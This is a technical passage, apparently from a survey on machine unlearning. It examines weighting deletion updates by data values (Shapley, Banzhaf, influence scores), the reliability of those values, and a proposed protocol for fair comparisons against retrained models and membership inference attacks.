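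Guo and colleagues' results suggest that outliers are also exposed when unlearning is only partial. When they ranked handwritten 3s and 8s by the size of the Newton step needed to delete them, oddly shaped digits needed the largest steps and typical ones the smallest. They conclude that outliers are harder to remove because the model tends to memorize their details. An outlier can have a positive, negative or zero data value, so data value alone is a poor guide to how strongly to unlearn an example.

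### SHAPr, an earlier measure of privacy risk

Before Wen and colleagues' study, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2021) proposed in *SHAPR* using Shapley values directly to measure privacy risk. Their score, SHAPr, is each training record's nearest-neighbour Shapley value, calculated from the trained model's outputs. They interpret a score of zero as no membership risk and a higher positive score as a higher risk. They take a negative score to mean a lower risk, reasoning that the model didn't learn the record well and treats it much like unseen data.

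SHAPr was tested on ten data sets, including hospital, shopping and census records. Every record with a positive score was labelled as exposed, and these labels were compared with the records that an attack identified. For an attack based on the model's probabilities, the F1 score was above 0.8 on every data set. This score combines the share of labelled records that the attack identified with the share of identified records that had been labelled. For LiRA, the stronger attack on which U-LiRA is based, SHAPr was better than an existing risk score on most data sets and about equal on the rest.

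A high F1 score can be misleading when an attack identifies most of the training data. If the attack identifies 90% of the records, labelling every record as exposed gives an F1 score of 0.95. SHAPr's treatment of negative scores is also doubtful, because a mislabelled photograph can lower test accuracy and still be easy to identify, since the model has memorized its label.

### What this means for rules that spare valuable examples

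If Wen and colleagues' finding carries over to deletion requests, DVWU gives its weakest updates to some of the people who most need strong ones. Wen and colleagues attacked ordinary trained models and didn't unlearn anything. But an example with a weight of 0.005 keeps nearly all its influence, so an attack on it should work about as well after DVWU as before. A value-weighted rule meant to protect privacy would need to give exposed examples larger weights, or at least set a minimum weight for them.

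Weights based on data value may also be open to manipulation. Wen and colleagues added 16 mislabelled copies of each of 50 images to the training data. The data values of 45 of the original images rose, and the average increase was 53%. Under DVWU's rule, a 53% increase in a positive value lowers the weight by about a third. An attacker who can add training data might therefore weaken the later deletion of someone else's record. Earlier work used this kind of poisoning to make records easier to identify.

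Deletion can also change which of the remaining examples are valuable. After Wen and colleagues removed the 10,000 most valuable images from CIFAR-10, 99% of the next 10,000 rose in value. Duddu and colleagues found that removing high-risk records doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones safer. A developer who sets weights by privacy risk would therefore need to update the risk estimates after large deletions.

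### Paying people to leave their data in

A developer who wants to keep valuable data can also offer to pay people for permission, and fully unlearn the data of those who refuse. Cui and Cheung proposed a scheme in which the developer sets a price for each unit of data and people decide how much to leave in the model. To choose the best price, the developer has to know or estimate how much people value their privacy.

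Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, remove this requirement by raising the price in rounds. In each round, people decide how much data to leave in at the current price, and the offers stop once the developer has enough. In their basic model, a person who keeps x units private gets a benefit of k ln(x + 1), where k measures how much that person cares about privacy. Someone with nine units and a k of 10 would leave in none at a price of 1, five at a price of 2, and all nine at a price of 10.

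In 5,000 simulated runs, this scheme achieved at least 99% of the total benefit of personalized prices set with full knowledge of everyone's preferences. The result depends on assumed preferences, not on real people's choices. Han and colleagues treat every unit of data as equally useful to the model, since the developer's loss depends only on the total amount deleted. To keep the most valuable examples, a developer would have to base the payments on data values and offer more for examples with higher values.

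## How reliable are the data values used as weights?

Weights and payments based on data values are only as reliable as those values. Random variation between training runs, the analyst's choices and shortcuts in the calculation introduce errors. Each deletion also changes the values of the remaining data. Even exact values can mislead when related examples are deleted together, or when the same test cases are used both to calculate the values and to measure accuracy.

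### Random variation between training runs

A neural network trained twice on the same data reaches slightly different accuracies, and the difference can easily exceed the effect of removing one example. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, valued CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the random seed. They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values. The estimates for mislabelled images overlapped widely with those for correctly labelled ones.

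Averaging many runs for each subset would reduce the noise but multiply the computation. DVWU's tests largely avoid this noise because their linear models have a single best solution and nearest-neighbour values involve no random training. A developer who took leave-one-out values from a neural network would have to deal with it.

DVWU's rule is very sensitive to noise around zero. Suppose 10,000 examples have no real effect, but noise spreads their estimated values evenly between −0.001 and 0.001. About half would get a weight of 1. The smallest positive estimate would typically be around 0.0000002, so with α at 0.5, an example estimated at 0.0005 would get a weight of 0.0002. Noise alone would determine which examples the developer unlearns fully and which stay almost untouched.

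### The case for the Banzhaf value

Wang and Jia looked for the value that noise disturbs least. Leave-one-out and Shapley values belong to a family called semivalues, which average an example's contributions to groups of other examples but weight the group sizes differently. The Banzhaf value, another member, counts every group equally:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

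Most groups contain about half the data, so they dominate the average. The leave-one-out value depends on a single comparison. The Shapley value gives each group size the same total weight, so noise in the scores of the few very small and very large groups affects it a lot.

Wang and Jia define a safety margin as the smallest change in the performance scores that could reverse the order of two clearly distinguishable examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all semivalues. It is also easier to estimate, because it equals the average performance of models trained on random subsets that include the example minus the average for subsets that don't, so every trained model helps to estimate every example's value. However, Banzhaf values need not add up to the total gain in performance, which matters for dividing money but not for ranking examples.

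This guarantee concerns noise in a given performance score. It doesn't help an analyst decide which score to use.

### Choices that the analyst makes

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, argue that many of these decisions lie outside the machine-learning task and threaten the fairness that Shapley values are supposed to provide. In a longer paper, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), they varied three choices:

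- **Small subsets.** A handful of examples may be too few to train a sensible model. They treated subsets below a certain size as no data at all, and varied that size up to 10% of the data set.
- **The scale of the score.** They measured regression error by the mean squared error or by its square root. Both always rank models in the same order.
- **The cost of errors.** They varied the penalty for false positives from 1 to 1.5 times the credit for true positives.

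On a credit data set, the small-subset choice alone could raise the median person's payout by about five times the average payout. Across all the data sets and choices, between 2% and 5% of all examples could move into or out of the lowest-valued 10%, which is a large share of a group that size.

Diehl and Wilson also show that an analyst can search a set of defensible choices for the one that most favours a chosen group, often with little extra computation. Their analysis excludes nearest-neighbour Shapley values, which come from a formula. But that formula also involves choices, such as the number of neighbours (K), the features that define distance and how to treat subsets with fewer than K examples.

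Routine data preparation can also affect data values. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, removed some entries from nine data sets and then applied 12 methods that either filled the gaps or dropped incomplete rows or columns. In one comparison of Shapley estimates, two of these methods gave rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.32, so they agreed on the order of only about 66% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may be sampling error, because the Shapley values were random estimates.

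In a data set where 91% of examples belonged to one class, Naggita and LaChance found lower Shapley values for the rarer class. DVWU generally unlearns low-value examples more strongly, so such errors could affect some groups more than others.

Both studies cast doubt on the Banzhaf value as a general remedy. Naggita and LaChance found that its rankings also depended on how they filled the gaps. Diehl and Wilson found it much steadier than the Shapley value when they changed the treatment of small subsets, but about as unstable as the Shapley value when they varied their other two choices.

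*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) is more favourable and reports a "consistent robustness advantage" for Banzhaf. One of its tests compares the rankings from logistic regression with those from a simple neural network. The table gives their rank correlations and standard errors:

| Data set | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.62 ± 0.21 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
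| Titanic | 0.71 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| Heart | 0.65 ± 0.21 | 0.93 ± 0.07 |

Banzhaf has the higher average each time, but the standard errors are too large for these differences to be conclusive. Banzhaf may well be the safer choice, especially for networks with noisy training. The analyst still has to justify the performance measure.

### Approximation error

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Data Valuation Meets the Right to Be Forgotten in Model Markets*, note that computing exact Shapley values is #P-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known. Analysts can instead estimate the values by sampling random orders of arrival, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders.

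Suppose an example's true value is 0.0001 and its contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 1,000 orders, the standard error is about 0.0003, or three times the value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the value would take a million orders.

Nearest-neighbour Shapley values can be computed without sampling, but they measure an example's value to a nearest-neighbour classifier rather than to a neural network. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Losing is for Cherishing*, compared valuation methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by removing the highest- or lowest-valued images and retraining a network. With nearest-neighbour Shapley values, the two removals had nearly the same effect on the network. These values may therefore be unreliable for weighting updates to a neural network, although better image features might improve the result.

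Researchers disagree about how far to trust influence functions in deep networks. The estimates predict a small shift from the current parameters, but a deep network retrained from a new starting point may reach a quite different solution. Xia and colleagues write that unlearning methods based on influence functions are mostly limited to linear models or fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues found that influence scores were less stable across data sets, but they tested only a simplified version that dropped the Hessian to save computation.

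There is also evidence that data values can be reliable. Kleiman and colleagues used influence scores to find thousands of CIFAR-10 images that a network could do without. That task needs only a rough ranking, so the scores can be useful even if their sizes are wrong. A rough ranking is not enough for DVWU, because its weights depend on whether each value is positive and how large it is relative to the smallest positive value.

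### Estimating values by unlearning

Ma and colleagues propose Unlearning Shapley, which replaces the many retraining runs with unlearning. To estimate how a model would perform without a subset, they start from the fully trained model and run gradient ascent on that subset. Two penalties keep the parameters and test-set outputs close to the original model's. They then use the drop in performance in the Shapley formula.

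The method took 5.4 minutes to unlearn a million texts from GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, whereas training on the same amount of text took 17.7 hours. But the rank correlation between the method's values and exact Shapley values was only 0.28 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.14 on text. These figures are also imprecise, because Ma and colleagues valued just ten subsets of each image collection and three text collections.

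The scores correlated somewhat better with the performance of models retrained without each subset, at −0.65, −0.19 and −0.54. A negative correlation is desirable here because removing valuable data should lower performance. Unlearning Shapley was also relatively poor at finding mislabelled images. Ma and colleagues suggest that unlearning a wrong label changes a trained model less than leaving it out of training would.

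Using these values to guide unlearning would be circular. If the unlearning algorithm fails to remove an important example, performance doesn't drop, so the example gets a value of zero. DVWU then makes no update for it, and the zero value makes this seem correct. To detect the error, the developer would need values from retraining or some other independent method.

### Values change after each deletion

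In *DeRDaVa*, Tian, Sim and colleagues (2023) simulated deletions among ten data sources and recalculated the values of those that remained. The new values differed significantly from the old ones on average, and varied widely depending on which sources had left.

He and colleagues attribute DVWU's weaker results with leave-one-out values to this problem, because they say these values become less accurate as deletions accumulate. However, the version that updated these values after each round also did worse than the alternatives on their first synthetic data set. Outdated values alone therefore do not fully explain the weaker results, unless the updates were inaccurate too. He and colleagues list HSV-KNN, a method for nearest-neighbour Shapley values, as part of the update procedure.

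DeRDaVa, short for "deletion-robust data valuation", tries to avoid recalculation by anticipating deletions. Let R be the random set of data that will remain and φᵢ(R) the Shapley value of example i within it. The DeRDaVa score is

$$\tau_i=\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\mathbb{1}(i\in R)\,\phi_i(R)\bigr]$$

so an example earns nothing in the cases where it has left. Take the duplicates a and b, which together add 0.2 to accuracy, and suppose that a will certainly stay while b has a 70% chance of staying. If both stay, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. If b leaves, a's value rises to 0.2. The scores are

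$$\tau_a=0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.2=0.13,\qquad \tau_b=0.7\times0.1=0.07$$

In the simulations, the average recalculated value almost matched the DeRDaVa score. This confirms the calculation, but the match nearly follows from the score's definition. The developer must still estimate how likely each person is to leave, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that people could misreport their likelihood of leaving. DeRDaVa is also designed to pay contributors fairly before anyone knows who will leave. Because its score is an average over possible requests, it can still be wrong for a particular request.

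Xia and colleagues address models that follow the SISA design, which trains a separate submodel on each shard of data. Ordinary Shapley values can conflict in these models because a shard's value may differ from the sum of its members' values. Suppose three identical examples together add 0.3 to accuracy, with two in one shard and the third in another. If the examples are valued separately, each is worth 0.1, so the pair is worth 0.2. But if the shards are valued as units, each shard is worth 0.15.

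In the sharded Shapley value of Xia and colleagues, each shard's value equals the sum of its members' values, and equally useful shards have equal values. The paired examples would then get 0.075 each and the third 0.15. This resolves the conflict, but an example's value now depends on which shard the developer happened to put it in. After a deletion, Xia and colleagues update the values by estimating how much each one changes, which is at least ten times faster than recalculating them.

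### Deleting related examples together

Up-to-date, error-free values can still give the wrong weights. If one request covers both duplicates, a and b, each has a leave-one-out value of zero, so DVWU doesn't change the model and its accuracy stays at 0.7. A model retrained without a and b has an accuracy of 0.5.

Shapley values don't solve this. With α at 0.5, each duplicate gets a weight of 0.5 whether the request covers one or both, although only deleting both should reduce accuracy. The developer could value the requested examples as a group, but calculating that value exactly requires the retrained reference.

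Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, show how much information is lost when one number stands for each example. They imagine a task that draws equally on three types of data, A, B and C, held by three clients. In one case, each client holds a different type. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both hold A and B, and client 3 holds C. All three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, but deletion has different effects:

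| Clients whose data remain | Performance if each holds a different type | Performance if clients 1 and 2 hold the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Any rule that sets weights from Shapley values alone gives client 1 the same weight in both cases, even though deleting client 1's data lowers performance by a third in one case and not at all in the other.

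Wang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the performance measure, Shapley values may do no better than random guessing at deciding which of two data sets is more useful. They extend this worst-case result to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. In some experiments, selecting data by Shapley value clearly beats random selection, while in others it has no benefit.

They also prove that selection works when the data consist of good and bad examples and replacing a bad one with a good one never reduces performance. This is consistent with the successful use of Shapley values to find wrong labels. He et al. added noise to all their synthetic data sets, at ratios from 5% to 25%. DVWU's synthetic tests may therefore have been close to the conditions in which Shapley values work best, and its advantage could shrink on clean data.

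### Values fitted to the test cases

The analyst also has to choose the cases on which to measure performance when calculating data values. If the analyst later tests the unlearned model's accuracy on the same cases, information from the test has leaked into the weights, which favour training examples that happen to help on those cases. The measured accuracy then overstates how well the model would do on new cases.

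A training example with no real value shows how this happens. Suppose that including it changes the model's answers to ten of 9,000 test cases, and that each change is equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake. Its average effect on accuracy is then zero. But a developer who keeps its influence only when the corrections outnumber the mistakes gains an average of 1.23 correct answers on these test cases. If the effects of 100 such examples add up, measured accuracy rises by about 1.4 percentage points, while accuracy on new cases doesn't change.

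DVWU's tests appear to have this problem. Its nearest-neighbour method "computes values based on sample distances to the test set". DVWU splits its synthetic and credit data sets into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and the description of the split mentions no third part for calculating values. In the first synthetic data set, the 9,000 cases used to measure accuracy therefore probably also determined the weights. Retraining and the unweighted methods had no such access to the test cases.

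Leakage probably doesn't explain all of DVWU's advantage, since removing the influence of wrongly labelled examples should also improve accuracy on new data. The reported accuracies can't distinguish the two effects, but calculating the values on a separate validation set would.

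## What must a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fair test of value-based weights changes only the weights. Published tests often also change the total amount of unlearning, the layers updated or the tuning, so a better score has several possible explanations. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) see a similar problem with language models, where reweighting the deleted examples helps but it is unclear exactly what the weights do. They distinguish between emphasizing examples that the model has not yet unlearned enough and emphasizing the most influential examples.

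The protocol in this section is a proposal, not an established standard. Several studies supply parts of it, but none sets out the whole.

### Seven arms

The test compares seven models, or "arms". Two of them need no unlearning: the retrained reference and the untouched original model. The other five apply the same update to the same forget set with different weights. The table uses the five examples and DVWU weights from the earlier illustration, which have a mean of 0.311:

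| Deleted example | Uniform | Value-based | Constant | Shuffled (one draw) | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 1 | 0.311 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Slightly helpful | 1 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Helpful | 1 | 0.05 | 0.311 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Very helpful | 1 | 0.005 | 0.311 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| No effect | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 1 |

**The retrained reference** is the target. Without it, nobody can tell whether high accuracy is a success or a sign of incomplete unlearning.

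**The untouched model** gives the scores a method would get by doing nothing. If the value-based arm is about as accurate and about as easy to attack as this model, its value weights have mostly prevented unlearning. Khan and colleagues include this baseline for the same reason.

**Uniform weighting** is the conventional method that value-based weights are supposed to improve on.

**The constant weight** is the most important control because it tests whether small weights just mean less unlearning. In least-squares regression, a full Newton step lands exactly on the retrained model, and a constant weight of 0.311 moves the model 31.1% of the way there. If retraining lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%, and accuracy falls evenly along the way, the constant-weight model is about 91.4% accurate. That is 1.4 points higher than uniform weighting, without using any information about which examples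 are valuable.

For gradient ascent, multiplying every weight by 0.311 is the same as multiplying the step size by 0.311. DVWU's neural-network tests therefore compared two step sizes as well as two sets of weights.

A theorem about IMU, the method that unlearns influential examples most strongly, has the same problem. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on how far a logistic regression moves during unlearning, proportional to the square of the learning rate times the square of the largest example weight. IMU's weights add up to 1, so 5,000 equally influential examples would each get a weight of 1/5,000. Dividing the learning rate of uniform gradient ascent by 5,000 would lower the limit by just as much. The theorem therefore can't show that influence scores protect the model, and the paper says it isn't intended to rank the methods.

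Updates with the same mean weight may still differ in size. If the gradients of the five examples all point the same way, and the harmful example's gradient has length 6 while the others have length 1, the value-based update has length 6.555, compared with 3.11 for the constant weight. A second constant-weight run with a weight of about 0.656 would match the length of the value-based update. The shuffled and reversed arms need the same adjustment.

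**Shuffled weights** are the same weights reassigned to examples at random. They test whether unequal weights help regardless of which examples get them. They might, since Pal and colleagues found that unlearning a random 5% of a forget set could work as well as unlearning all of it, given enough passes. For a filter, the equivalent control is to skip the same number of examples at random. Kleiman and colleagues used this control when they retrained models without the skipped examples, and random skipping did worse than skipping low-influence examples. They did not use it when they tested the unlearning algorithms.

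Shuffling the weights also provides a simple statistical test. If the values contain no useful information, the value-based arm has a 1 in 100 chance of beating all 99 shuffled arms.

**Reversed weights** give the largest weight to the example that had the smallest. If data values matter in the way DVWU assumes, this arm should preserve less accuracy than the shuffled one. It would also help settle the conflict between DVWU and IMU, because reversing DVWU's weights produces a rule that, like IMU, unlearns very helpful examples strongly and harmful ones weakly. If the reversed arm came closer to the retrained reference, that would count against DVWU's rule and in favour of IMU's.

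### Choosing the forget sets

A random forget set shows how a method performs on typical requests, but it contains few valuable examples. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *FaLW* that most evaluations use fairly balanced forget sets, but real requests, such as one to delete a user's activity records, may be long-tailed, with many examples of a few kinds and few of the rest.

The protocol therefore adds stratified forget sets. The experimenter sorts the training examples into groups, or strata, by value and draws equally from each. A forget set of 1,000 might contain 200 harmful examples, 200 of zero value, and 200 each of low, medium and high positive value. The strata should have the same mix of classes where possible, because removing every example of a class can do more harm than deleting valuable examples.

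The forget set has to include examples from all the value strata, with results reported for each stratum. A forget set drawn from a single stratum would be a poor test because its examples would have nearly the same value and so get nearly the same weight, making value-weighted deletion almost identical to uniform deletion.

Data value can't identify every exposed example, as the mislabelled cat showed. A second set of strata, based on self-influence, would show whether a method neglects examples that the model has memorized but that have no value for test accuracy. Groups of near-duplicates also need their own forget sets, since the loss from deleting a whole group can't be inferred from its members' individual values.

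Before any unlearning, the experimenter should check that the model has memorized the forget set. Khan and colleagues require a memorization gap of at least 0.15, measured against the retrained reference. The benchmark MLLMU-Bench failed this test with their training recipe because its gap was 0.13. The threshold makes sense for a whole forget set but not for every stratum, because redundant examples should show almost no gap and a good method should leave the model's answers to them almost unchanged.

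### Separate data for values, tuning and testing

Calculating each example's value, choosing settings and comparing the arms each require a separate set of data held out from training. With 10,000 held-out examples, the experimenter could use 3,000 to calculate values, 2,000 to choose settings and 5,000 for the final test. A membership inference attack also needs unseen examples from the same strata as the deleted ones.

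The experimenter should also tune settings on different forget sets from those used in the final results. If the same 1,000 deletions are used for both, the settings may suit only those deletions. A developer who receives a new request wouldn't have that advantage.

### Equal tuning

Using identical settings for every arm can determine which one wins. Khan and colleagues cite GEMMU, a benchmark study of models that handle both images and text, in which the winning method changed when all methods shared a learning rate. Each arm should instead get the same number of tuning trials, comparable search ranges and the same rule for choosing the best trial.

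Fan and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates for IMU and uniform gradient ascent on images, but they also tuned the strength of IMU's penalty on large parameters. The two setups differed more when they made a model forget one pedestrian, where they ran gradient ascent for 30 epochs and IMU for 13 iterations. Gradient ascent damaged the model far more in that test, but an experimenter can't attribute this to influence scores because the amount of training also differed.

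Equal tuning has to include the work that went into designing a method. Triantafillou and colleagues, who organized the NeurIPS competition, point out that the teams had repeatedly adjusted their methods to improve the competition's own score, while the older methods came from other contexts. They therefore tested the methods on a second data set, of handwritten characters, first with the settings used for the face photographs and then with light tuning, which allowed three values for each of three settings. Some of the top entries still beat the older methods, but others did not.

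Two comparisons are useful for the control arms. The first gives all five weighted arms the same settings, which isolates the effect of the weights. The second tunes each arm separately. For gradient ascent, tuning the learning rate makes the uniform and constant-weight arms equivalent, because lowering the learning rate has the same effect as lowering the constant weight. If uniform weighting matches value-based weighting only in the second comparison, the weights were substituting for a better learning rate.

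The rule for choosing the best trial also matters. Kleiman and colleagues looked for settings that kept retain accuracy near its original level and lowered forget accuracy to test accuracy. This rule doesn't require a retrained model, but it assumes that deleted examples are as difficult as new ones. That assumption can fail for stratified forget sets, because a retrained model might get 99% of a redundant stratum right and 20% of a memorized one. For these sets, the experimenter needs retrained models for the tuning requests, and can then apply the chosen settings to the final requests without adjusting them.

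### The same layers and the same retained data

All arms should update the same layers, which IMU and its gradient-ascent baseline apparently did not.

Access to retained data can also change the result. IMU normally calculates influence from the forget set. When Fan and colleagues used the full training set for the curvature estimate, test accuracy rose from 92.89% to 93.69%, and running time rose from 56 to 345 seconds. The accuracy gain is about the same size as IMU's advantage over gradient ascent on random CIFAR-10 deletions.

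A value can also carry information about the retained data into an update that never uses those data directly. This happens in DVWU's gradient-ascent version, because a nearest-neighbour value depends on the whole training set. One solution is to end every arm with the same short period of training on the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly added such a repair phase to an older method that trains on random labels, because the competition methods already had one.

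### Comparing utility at the same level of privacy

An unlearning method usually has a setting that trades utility for privacy, such as the step size or the number of passes. Comparing two methods at one setting each can favour whichever unlearned less. A matched comparison proceeds in four steps:

1. Set a privacy limit, for example that a per-example attack such as U-LiRA may be right at most 55% of the time in every stratum.
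2. Run each arm at several strengths.
3. For each arm, discard the runs that exceed the limit in any stratum.
4. Compare the most accurate remaining runs with one another and with the retrained reference.

This can reverse a result. In an invented example, a developer deletes 1,000 photographs, 100 of them valuable. The default strength is 1, and strength 4 multiplies every weight by four.

| Model | Strength | Test accuracy | Attack success, valuable photographs | Attack success, other photographs |
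|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | 90.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Untouched model | 0 | 92.0% | 85% | 70% |
| Uniform weights | 1 | 90.1% | 54% | 53% |
| Value-based weights | 1 | 91.5% | 80% | 52% |
| Value-based weights | 4 | 90.7% | 68% | 53% |
| Value-based weights | 16 | 88.9% | 55% | 55% |

At the default strength, value-based weighting has 1.4 points higher test accuracy than uniform weighting, but the attack succeeds on 80% of the valuable photographs. The two methods look almost equally private when attack success is averaged over all 1,000 photographs, at 54.8% for value-based weighting and 53.1% for uniform weighting.

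Only two of the unlearned models meet a limit of 55% in every stratum. The one with uniform weighting has an accuracy of 90.1% and the one with value-based weighting 88.9%, so value-based weighting is now 1.2 points less accurate. To unlearn the valuable photographs enough, the developer had to multiply all the weights by 16, which made the model unlearn the other photographs too much.

Value-based weighting could still win a matched comparison fairly. If uniform weighting damaged the model and left it at 88%, while value-based weighting met the same limit at 89.8%, the weights would have prevented unnecessary damage. This kind of improvement is possible only where uniform weighting falls short of the retrained reference, which it does not do in the table above.

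One of IMU's tests comes close to this design. Fan and colleagues deleted half of CIFAR-10 and brought all the methods to about the same forget accuracy as the retrained reference:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 73.00% | 80.56% | – |
| Uniform gradient ascent | 73.78% | 71.77% | 51 |
| NPO | 72.95% | 70.11% | 164 |
| IMU | 72.94% | 76.64% | 166 |

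IMU's shortfall in test accuracy is less than half of gradient ascent's. Its membership inference attack score of 0.46 was also the closest to the reference's 0.58, while gradient ascent scored 0.36. These results are better evidence for IMU than those on smaller random forget sets, where neither method removed much. They still don't isolate the effect of the influence scores, because IMU updates only the last layer, and equal forget accuracy can hide large differences between individual examples.

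### Measuring distance to the retrained reference

A low attack success rate doesn't show that a model is close to the reference, because a badly damaged model can also produce one. Khan and colleagues measured how far the attack's accuracy was from 50%. They calculated this gap for each model before averaging, so that results of 45% and 55% would not cancel out. They compared the gap with each model's distance from the reference in forget and retain accuracy. Across five combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation was −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.06), so models that resisted the attack better were not reliably closer to the reference.

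The NeurIPS competition's ε offers a measure of distance for each deleted example. An evaluator collects the outputs of many unlearned and many retrained models on that example and looks for the cut-off that best separates the two groups. Some separations need two cut-offs, because one group's outputs may cluster in the middle of the other's. If the rule's false positive rate is FPR and its false negative rate is FNR, the estimate is

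$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

With a negligible δ, a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, the two terms are about 1.10 and 1.95, so the estimate of ε is the larger one, 1.95. Random guessing would give zero. Triantafillou and colleagues calculate ε for each example because two methods with similar overall values can treat many examples very differently. For a value-weighted method, the most useful figure is the 95th percentile of ε in the worst stratum, because the average would mix strongly unlearned examples with barely unlearned ones.

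Some tests should also use inputs that differ from the deleted ones. Khan and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions with shuffled answer options, had the models unlearn some of the questions, and tested them on those same questions with the options in a new order. On ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, the unlearned models answered 25% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 6% for the retrained reference.

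### Repeating the test

Both training and valuation involve chance, so the experimenter should repeat both. One option is to train ten original models with different random seeds and calculate the data values five times for each. Nearest-neighbour values involve no random training, so repeating their calculation means drawing a new valuation set each time. For each original model, the experimenter averages the results over the five valuations, then compares the arms. This gives ten independent differences, not 50, because the five valuations share a model.

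Starting every arm from the same original model removes much of the noise. Suppose value-based weighting is better by 0.8 points on average, and the difference varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 1.5 points with ten models, but about −1.7 to 3.3 with three, which is compatible with value-based weighting being clearly worse.

Kleiman and colleagues averaged their accuracy results over three runs, which may be too few to detect small losses. Fan and colleagues used ten seeds for random CIFAR-10 deletions. In that test, IMU beat gradient ascent by 0.74 points, and each method's accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so chance in the unlearning runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

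The choice of valuation method can matter more than the seed. Kleiman and colleagues compared the 14,000 lowest-ranked CIFAR-100 images from each of two influence methods. Only 21% of the images on at least one list were on both, so a result found with one method may not hold with the other.

When full repetition takes too much computation, the experimenter can train one pool of models and draw repeated samples from it (bootstrapping). Triantafillou and colleagues found that this and most other ways of saving computation preserved the ranking of methods. The attack's cut-offs should come from different models than those in the final test, since otherwise the attack may fit accidental patterns and seem stronger than it is.

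A difference that isn't statistically significant does not prove that two methods are equally private. TOFU, for example, measures forgetting with a p-value for the difference between unlearned and retrained models, and counts a high p-value as success. Pal and colleagues warn that this measure can be insensitive above 0.1. A high p-value can also result from a test with too few questions.

It is better to decide beforehand how much extra risk is acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval for the increase stays below that limit. When Kleiman and colleagues skipped 60% of the examples before running the top-ranked competition algorithm, average attack accuracy fell by 0.2 points. If the errors of the two measurements are independent, the confidence interval runs from a decrease of 1.6 points to an increase of 1.2. This would rule out an increase of two points in average attack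 accuracy, but not a large increase for a few people.

### Counting the full cost

A fair runtime includes valuation, later revaluation and tuning. Let V be the one-time cost in seconds, s the time saved on each request, and r the time spent on revaluation after each request. The method breaks even after

$$N=\frac{V}{s-r}$$

requests, provided that s is greater than r. If valuation takes 600 seconds once and saves 20 seconds per request, it pays for itself after 30 requests. Other costs can change the result considerably:

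| Case | One-time cost | Saved per request | Revaluation per request | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation only | 600 s | 20 s | 0 s | 30 requests |
| With 1,800 s of extra tuning | 2,400 s | 20 s | 0 s | 120 requests |
| With short revaluations | 600 s | 20 s | 15 s | 120 requests |
| With long revaluations | 600 s | 20 s | 25 s | Never |

Kleiman and colleagues' filter cut running time by up to about half, so a filter could plausibly save up to 20 seconds on an update that takes 40. DVWU's update, however, takes slightly longer than the unweighted Newton step. It can save time compared with retraining but not compared with Newton, so the extra time is justified only if the results are better. The same is true of IMU compared with gradient ascent.

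Revaluation could easily take most of the time. He and colleagues say that HSV-KNN, which they use to update the values, needs a number of operations proportional to

$$m\log(m)\,d\,(K+1)$$

for m deletions, d features and K neighbours. With 1,000 deletions, 20 features and K = 5, this is about 1.2 million, if the logarithm has base 2. By their formulas, the weighted gradients need about 20,000 operations and inverting the Hessian about 8,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the real ratio may be quite different. DVWU also recalculates the values whenever it falls back to retraining.

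Updating IMU's influence scores in every epoch may not be worth the time. When Fan and colleagues did this instead of calculating the scores only at the start, the running time rose from 56 to 231 seconds and test accuracy fell from 91.86% to 91.71%.

One of Kleiman and colleagues' influence methods also needs extra storage because it keeps a compressed gradient for every training example. For 50,000 examples, with 4,096 four-byte numbers per gradient, that takes about 0.8 gigabytes. These gradients come from people's data, so the developer should delete a person's stored gradient along with the original record.

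### Which controls do published tests already include?

The table compares the main tests of the three methods with the protocol:

| Control | He and colleagues (DVWU) | Fan and colleagues (IMU) | Kleiman and colleagues (filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | Yes | Yes | In some tests |
| Untouched model | No | Yes | Not for the attack |
| Uniform weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant smaller weight | No | No | No |
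| Shuffled weights or random skipping | No | No | Only when retraining |
| Reversed weights | No | No | No |
| Forget sets stratified by value | No | No | No |
| Values independent of the final test data | Apparently not | Yes | No |
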